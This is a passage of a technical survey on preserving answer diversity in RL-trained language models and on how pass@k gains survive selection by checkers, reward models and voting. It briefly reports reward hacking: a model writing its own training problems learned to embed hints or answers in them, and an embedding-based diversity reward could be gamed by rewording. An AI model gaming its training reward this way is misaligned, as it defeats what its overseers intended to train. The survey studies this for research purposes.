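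These tests measure how many valid outcomes a model finds, and the benefit may not carry over to pass@k in maths. If an outcome is defined as the final number, all correct answers in a group share one frequency and get the same multiplier. GRPO's division by the standard deviation then cancels this multiplier, leaving the update unchanged. The method can help on such problems only if something else, such as a classifier, separates the correct answers by solution approach.

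Sampling in proportion to reward also lowers the average reward of a single answer when rewards are graded. If one outcome scores 1 and a hundred others score 0.1, the policy gives the best outcome only 9% of the time, and its average reward per answer is 0.18.

### A reward for differing from the group

DARLING, a method from Meta described in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), uses a trained classifier to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. It multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of other answers in the group that differ from it in meaning. If two of four jokes about programming make the same pun on "bug", each differs from two of the other three, so its score is multiplied by 2/3. The remaining two jokes keep their full scores if each differs from all the others. A wrong answer to a maths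 problem still gets zero, however unusual it is.

Two Llama models were trained on 10,000 user prompts. Quality was measured by win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, and variety by the number of distinct answers per prompt on NoveltyBench.

| Model and training | Win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
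| Llama-3.3-70B, before training | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

DARLING also had higher pass@1 and pass@k than GRPO when Li, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on competition maths. The count of distinct answers is weaker evidence than these maths results, because DARLING's classifier learned from the same human judgements as NoveltyBench's. A policy that exploited a mistake that both classifiers make would appear more varied than it is.

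If a reward for varied answers measures the wrong kind of difference, a model can increase it without finding new solutions. *Creative Priming* (2026) describes an alternative reward based on the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. A change of tone or vocabulary may increase this distance, so a model could earn the reward by rewording one solution. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) also uses embeddings, but gives a bonus only when the answers in a group are spread out enough. This prevents tiny differences from earning the bonus, though larger differences in style still could.

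A classifier of meaning can also count differences that don't matter to the user. Li, Zhang and colleagues asked the 70B model for one shop that sells leather wallets, four times before training with DARLING and four times after. Before training, it suggested Amazon every time. After training, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, for different reasons. The researchers describe the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct, but a user who wants a choice of shops gets only three from the four answers.

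For maths, *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) measures variety in a way that is closer to what matters for pass@k. A language model judge reads the problem and all the sampled solutions together, then groups the solutions by overall strategy. Correct solutions in small groups get more weight. Rewording a solution should not change its group, but the method depends on whether the judge can recognise when two long solutions use the same idea.

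### Averaging weights and varying the problems

Dang and colleagues averaged the weights (the numbers that fine-tuning adjusts) of two checkpoints, one saved after the first pass through the data and one saved later. The averaged model combined the earlier checkpoint's higher pass@k with the later one's higher pass@1, and it is no larger or slower than the original.

With the small Gemma model on GSM8K, pass@1 and pass@k of the averaged model both rose throughout fine-tuning. On MATH500, the averaged model did 5% to 7% better than the last checkpoint when a reward model or majority vote chose among many answers. Averaging reduced both the mean failure rate and its variance across problems, while raising the temperature reduced the variance but increased the mean.

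Reinforcement learning with GRPO also reached a higher pass@1 with less data when it started from the averaged weights than from either an early or a late checkpoint. Starting from the averaged weights is useful because reinforcement learning did not restore the pass@k that the ordinary checkpoints had lost.

Another approach is to keep changing the training problems. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@1*, added 36,000 reworded problems to 12,000 maths problems and replaced the reworded ones after 300 steps. Entropy fell more slowly with the larger set and began to rise after the replacement, and pass@32 improved.

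They then had the model write its own variants. When the model solves a hard problem in some attempts but not others, it uses one of its correct solutions to write new problems that should have the same answer. It then tries to solve these, and its answers are checked against the original one, so nobody has to write new solutions. A differently worded problem may also lead the model to a different method.

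At first, the model got a reward for writing any new problem it could solve at least once, and it learned to put hints, or even the answer, into the problem. Liang and colleagues fixed this by rewarding only problems the model solved at a moderate rate, which excluded those that gave away their answers.

With Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, this method raised pass@32 by 18.3 percentage points on AIME 2024 and 22.8 on AIME 2025, while ordinary RLVR brought little improvement. Each benchmark has only 30 problems, so the gains are about five and seven problems. Across all models and 12 benchmarks, the average advantage over ordinary RLVR was about 3 points. The method also generates and solves extra problems at every step, so some of the gain may come from the additional computation.

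### Sampling differently without more training

The simplest remedy is to vary the temperature. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, drew 1,024 answers per problem at each of 12 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one answer at zero. Across four Qwen3 models and five benchmarks, combining these answers raised the share of solved problems by 7.3 percentage points compared with drawing 1,024 answers at a temperature of 0.6. Average accuracy hardly changed with temperature, so drawing from several temperatures barely lowers pass@1.

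The combined set contains about 12 times as many answers, which could explain the gain by itself. To check this, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe drew 13,312 answers at one temperature from Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025. Some of these answers seemed to solve extra problems, but GPT-5 judged their reasoning invalid. Spreading the samples over several temperatures solved two more problems. This control is useful but covers only one model and 30 problems.

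Chance can also make a problem look solvable at only one temperature. In the paper's main example, the model solved a problem twice in 1,024 attempts at 0.7 and never at 0.9. Even if the true success rate were two in 1,024 at both temperatures, there would be about a 13.5% chance that all 1,024 attempts at 0.9 would fail.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) instead samples from a sharpened version of the base model, which makes likely answers even likelier. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this gave a higher pass@k than GRPO at almost every k above 1 on maths, science and code, and at least matched the base model at large k. Sharpening a model's answers therefore doesn't have to lower its coverage.

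For open-ended requests, a user can ask for several answers in one reply. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ask the model for five responses and a probability for each. They argue that a request for one joke leads to the most typical joke, while a request for a distribution leads to a spread of jokes like the one in the base model's training data. In creative writing, their method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those requested one at a time.

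People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, almost all of the improvement came from asking for a list. Also asking for probabilities mattered more for poems and stories. Lists lowered quality somewhat, with or without probabilities, though less in larger models. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) independently tested Verbalized Sampling on simple questions with many valid answers and found no advantage over asking the model to list them all. Within 100 answers, GPT-4o found 93% of the valid ones when asked to list them all and 78% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For Llama 8B, the figures were 92% and 89%.

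Zhang, Yu and colleagues used the method to write maths training problems. They fine-tuned three small models on 1,000 of these problems, with solutions from a larger model. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 30.6% when the generator wrote one problem per request, 34.3% when it wrote a plain list of problems, and 36.1% when it listed problems with their probabilities. These results do not show whether the prompt itself would raise pass@k on a hard problem.

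Other methods train a model to produce variety on demand. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) adds special tokens to the prompt, each of which selects a different kind of answer. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model so that users can control how varied its answers are, and reports that starting reinforcement learning from this model preserved variety in maths and code.

### Which kinds of variety raise pass@k?

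As the earlier example of two methods showed, keeping a rarely used method raises pass@k on problems that only this method can solve. Varying the wording doesn't help on these problems, because ten differently worded attempts using the wrong method all fail. Varying the final answer helps only if one of the answers is correct, and on a problem with one correct number, all the other answers are mistakes.

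In Dang and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, the solutions' embeddings became more alike, and the final answers and sequences of calculations became less varied. Because these changes happened together, the results don't show which one lowered pass@k.

Inverse probability scaling can keep a policy's end points varied without keeping the paths to them varied. Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two equally rewarded end points, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by seven. A policy trained with ordinary GRPO almost always went to the first. With inverse probability scaling, the policy kept reaching both but still settled on a few paths to each. Similarly, a model trained on maths would keep several final answers but only one or two ways of reaching each.

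The forward KL and JS penalties may raise pass@k without preserving several methods for each problem. In tests by Li, Zhou and colleagues, models trained with GRPO, DAPO or the reverse KL could solve only about 85% of the problems the starting model had solved. A penalty would raise pass@k even if it kept only one working method for each of the lost problems.

Entropy doesn't distinguish between these cases. A model that rewords one failing method has high entropy but never solves the problem, while a model that always uses one working method solves it every time. Temperature acts on individual tokens and can change any of the three kinds of variety, which may be why Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe found no consistent link between higher temperatures and better reasoning.

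## How much of the gain survives when the best answer must be picked without an answer key?

Pass@k is an upper limit on the accuracy of any method of choosing one answer from k. Even with a checker that rarely makes mistakes, accuracy can be far below this limit.

Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, and the user picks one accepted answer at random. If p is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, the chosen answer is correct with probability

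p / (p + 0.05(1 - p)),

provided the checker accepts at least one. Extra samples make an accepted answer more likely but don't change this probability.

| k | pass@k, p = 0.1 | Chosen answer correct, p = 0.1 | pass@k, p = 0.01 | Chosen answer correct, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 54.6% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 69.0% | 63.4% | 16.8% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 69.0% | 100.0% | 16.8% |

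At p = 0.01, accepted wrong answers outnumber correct ones by about five to one. To reach 90% accuracy on such a problem, the checker could accept at most about one in 890 wrong answers. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) credits earlier theoretical work with showing that wrongly accepted answers limit accuracy in this way.

With a faulty checker, raising p still helps long after pass@k has leveled off. An increase from 0.1 to 0.3 barely changes pass@100, but it raises the accuracy of the chosen answer from 69% to 90%. Training for pass@100 would give this problem almost no weight (0.003 at p = 0.1).

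Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, measured the effect of random checking errors. A model with one billion parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 512 grade-school maths problems. A single answer was correct 20.9% of the time. With a perfect checker, best-of-32 reached 77.2%, the same as pass@32. When Hou reversed some of the checker's verdicts at random, best-of-32 fell to 53.1% with 10% reversed and 28.7% with 30% reversed. Majority voting, which needs no checker, reached 45.5%.

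The same errors did much less harm in training. With 10% of the verdicts reversed, two GRPO runs kept 91% and 106% of the improvement from a perfect checker. Random errors shrink the average reward gap between correct and wrong answers without reversing it. Training also averages over many answers, whereas selection may depend on a single verdict. Consistent errors don't average out, and when the checker looked only at an answer's format, training kept 16% to 30% of the improvement and selection gained almost nothing.

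### Why best-of-k can get worse as k grows

When a reward model picks the best of k answers, it can pick a rare wrong answer with too high a score over a correct one. Suppose 10% of a policy's answers are correct and score 0.9, while 0.1% are wrong but score 1. The rest are wrong and score 0. Best-of-k is correct only if the sample includes a correct answer and none of the overrated ones.

| k | pass@k | Best-of-k accuracy |
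|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 64.5% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 94.6% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 36.8% |
| 5,000 | 100.0% | 0.7% |

Average squared error, the usual measure of a reward model's accuracy, is only 0.002 on the policy's answers. But a large sample usually includes the answer that the reward model overrates, and best-of-k then always chooses it.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives a general theory of this decline. It compares best-of-k with a better policy π* and measures how well the reference policy covers π*'s answers. The coverage coefficient C is the average of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over answers y drawn from π*. If π* always gives one answer, and the reference policy gives that answer 1% of the time, C is 100. C is defined for a single prompt, whereas coverage in the earlier sections is the share of problems solved.

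Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the reference policy's answers, with rewards between 0 and 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues prove that the average true reward of best-of-k falls short of π*'s by at most

C/k + ε√k,

once k is large enough compared with C. The first term falls as k grows because the sample is more likely to include a good answer. The second term rises because a larger sample includes more of the rare answers on which the reward model may be badly wrong. They also prove that the harm can really grow at the rate of the second term.

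Even with the best choice of k, best-of-k guarantees a shortfall of at most about (Cε²)^(1/3), while the best any method can guarantee is about (Cε²)^(1/2). If Cε² is 0.001, these limits are about 0.10 and 0.03. Better coverage lowers both limits.

Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how much a high score can raise an answer's probability. It multiplies each answer's reference probability by

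max(0, (score - λ)/β),

where λ makes the new probabilities add up to 1 and β sets the degree of caution. In practice, the method estimates λ from the k samples. It then goes through the answers, accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first one it accepts.

In the example above, β = 0.05 gives a correct answer 98.8% of the time once k is large, and further samples don't lower that rate. But the result depends on β. At β = 1 the method is too conservative and gives a correct answer only 18% of the time, and below β = 0.0001 it always gives the overrated answer. Huang and colleagues prove that a suitable β achieves the best possible guarantee, up to a constant.

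Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic method on maths and multiple-choice questions, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt from the small model Phi-3-Mini. With the smallest of four reward models, best-of-k lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the two largest reward models, both methods raised it by 12% to 13%. The comparison gives the pessimistic method an advantage, because they chose the best β but kept k at 8,192. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) tested two Qwen models on GSM8K and found that for several scoring methods, the accuracy of the top-scored answer peaked at a small k and then fell.

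### Why a later paper found best-of-k optimal

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, which shares an author with the earlier paper, reaches a more favorable conclusion about best-of-N because it measures two things differently. It measures a reward model's error by how often the model ranks two answers from the reference policy in the wrong order, and success by win rate against that policy.

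Both changes favor best-of-k. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not the order of the answers, so best-of-k makes the same choices. The change in the measure of success matters when a few rare answers are much better than the rest. Suppose one answer scores 0.5 and beats 99% of reference answers, while another scores 1 and beats all of them. Choosing the first answer instead of the second halves the reward but lowers the win rate by only one percentage point. The worst cases for best-of-k in the earlier paper depend on rare, high-value answers like the second.

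Under the new assumptions, best-of-k with a well-chosen k is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the pessimistic method can do much worse. The two papers' theorems don't contradict each other. When answers are either right or wrong, average reward and win rate rank policies the same way, and both papers show that best-of-k is close to optimal if k is well chosen.

Best-of-k can still get worse when k is too large. The later paper's method avoids this by choosing at random among the highest-scoring 1/M of the k answers, where M stays fixed as k grows. In the example, M = 20 would give a correct answer 98% of the time when k is large. With M = 5, the top fifth would include many ordinary wrong answers, and accuracy would be 50%. This method is simpler than the pessimistic one, but someone still has to choose M.

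### Majority voting favors concentrated policies

Majority voting works only if the right answer is more common than every other answer. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) points out that voting accuracy therefore depends on how the wrong answers are divided as well as on p. If 40% of answers are right and the rest all repeat one mistake, voting accuracy falls from 40% with one sampled answer to 25% with 11, even though pass@11 is 99.6%.

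Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that as k grows, voting accuracy approaches the share of problems whose most common answer is right. They measured this limit using 256 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MATH500. At least one answer was right on 88% of the problems, but voting accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 answers. Only 20% of the problems had more than half of their answers right, so voting often succeeded without a majority because the wrong answers were spread across different answers.

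Hedging can make voting worse. In the earlier sorting example, the best policy for ten attempts writes the two versions almost equally often and has a pass@10 of 99.9%. If a vote picks one of its ten programs, and programs that behave the same way count as the same answer, the chosen program is right only about 51% of the time, compared with 60% for a policy that always writes the likelier version.

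Whether training for k answers helps can therefore depend on how the final answer is picked. Suppose such training lowers p from 0.80 to 0.70 on an easy problem and raises it from 0.01 to 0.05 on a hard one, where a particular wrong answer comes up 30% of the time. The table shows average accuracy over the two problems.

| How the user gets an answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
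| One attempt | 40.5% | 37.5% |
| 100 attempts, perfect checker | 81.7% | 99.7% |
| 100 attempts, checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers | 57.8% | 74.6% |
| 100 attempts, majority vote | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Picking the answer with the faulty checker keeps most of the gain, although accuracy stays well below pass@100. Majority voting keeps none of it, because the right answer to the hard problem is still less common than the wrong one.

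### Using frequency and scores to choose a short list

*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) considers a user who can submit several answers and needs only one to be right. The method samples n answers and groups those with the same final result. It drops every result whose share of the sample is below a threshold α, then submits the k remaining results with the highest scores. In the reward-model example above, a threshold of 1% would remove the overrated answer, as long as the correct answers all reach the same result.

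The theory assumes a single right answer, which the reference policy gives with probability p. If α is 3/(4p) times p², or simply 0.75p, and n is at least about 1/p times a logarithmic factor, the expected shortfall is at most about

e + √(ε²/(pk)),

where e is the reward model's error on the right answer. The threshold helps because the remaining results are fairly common, so a large error on any of them would add noticeably to ε². To push the right answer off the list, the reward model would have to score k other results at least as high. Di and colleagues prove that no method can have a better guarantee, apart from constants and logarithms. They also prove that majority voting can fail however large n is, and that best-of-n can get worse as n grows.

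The tests of the method used Qwen3-4B and a reward model trained on maths, with 500 samples per problem. The table shows how often at least one submitted answer was right, with α = 0.5%.

| Benchmark and method | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, majority voting | 86.4% | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| MATH500, highest scores | 83.6% | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| MATH500, Best-of-Majority | 86.8% | 89.6% | 90.2% |
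| AIME 2024, majority voting | 36.7% | 46.7% | 60.0% |
| AIME 2024, highest scores | 53.3% | 63.3% | 73.3% |
| AIME 2024, Best-of-Majority | 53.3% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

The gains are small, and one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. The ideal threshold also depends on p, which the user doesn't know. With α = 1.5%, ten submissions solved only 60% of the AIME problems, because the threshold removed rare right answers. Policies trained for pass@k could also lose right answers this way, since many of the problems they newly solve may still have a small p.

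### The gap in recent models

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured how well models choose among their own answers. They sampled 128 answers per problem from Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B on maths, code and puzzles. Their method, SCORPIO, has the model score random groups of four answers together and averages the scores over many rounds. Accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 percentage points below pass@128. The accuracy of Gemini-3.1-Pro, a more capable model, levelled off about 9 points below pass@8 when it chose among eight attempts at computer tasks.

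More rounds of scoring can't close this gap. Buvanesh and colleagues studied pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and separated random ranking errors from consistent ones. Further scoring may reveal a small preference for the right answer if the model ranks a pair wrongly half the time, but only confirms the mistake if the model does so nearly every time. They estimate that consistent errors would account for 91% to 99% of the remaining ranking error after unlimited rounds.

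Comparing answers helped with some of these errors. One problem asked for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers. Of GPT-OSS-20B's 128 answers, 45 were correct (1/576), but 67 were 576, based on the assumption that each number was greater than 1, so majority voting failed. When the model scored one of the wrong solutions alone, it gave full marks in 19 of 20 trials. When it scored the same solution in random groups of four, it gave 1 or 2 points out of 10 in 17 of 20 trials.

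Using a stronger judge also helped. When GPT-OSS-20B replaced Qwen3.5-4B as the judge of Qwen's answers, accuracy rose from 67.6% to 75.0% on competition maths and from 57.0% to 71.6% on code. These experiments measure the gap after selection, but they don't show how much of a training gain survives it, because they did not compare policies trained for one answer with policies trained for several.

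### Tests, reward models and human readers

A formal proof checker preserves the whole gain in pass@k, but unit tests come close only if they catch nearly all wrong programs. Tests written by a model may not catch that many. *Verification Trap* (2026) used such tests to choose among 64 programs, in tasks whose descriptions could contain a false premise. Adding more tests only modestly reduced the number of avoidable wrong choices, and the paper attributes this small effect to errors in the tests.

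Much of a gain in pass@k may disappear when a learned reward model is used to select the answer, as it did for Chow and colleagues, so developers need to measure accuracy after selection and choose k on problems with known answers. Transforming the reward for best-of-k, as InfAlign does, could make this problem worse if the reward model is unreliable, because it gives the most weight to the highest-scoring answers, which are more likely to be overrated.

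A person reading a short list can correct some of a reward model's mistakes, but the theorems about preference games assume that the user always picks the best answer. In the AIME experiment, a list of three answers included the right one 70% of the time, while the single top answer was right 53% of the time. A reader who recognises the right answer in four out of five of the lists that include it would be right 56% of the time, only 3 points better than taking the top answer.
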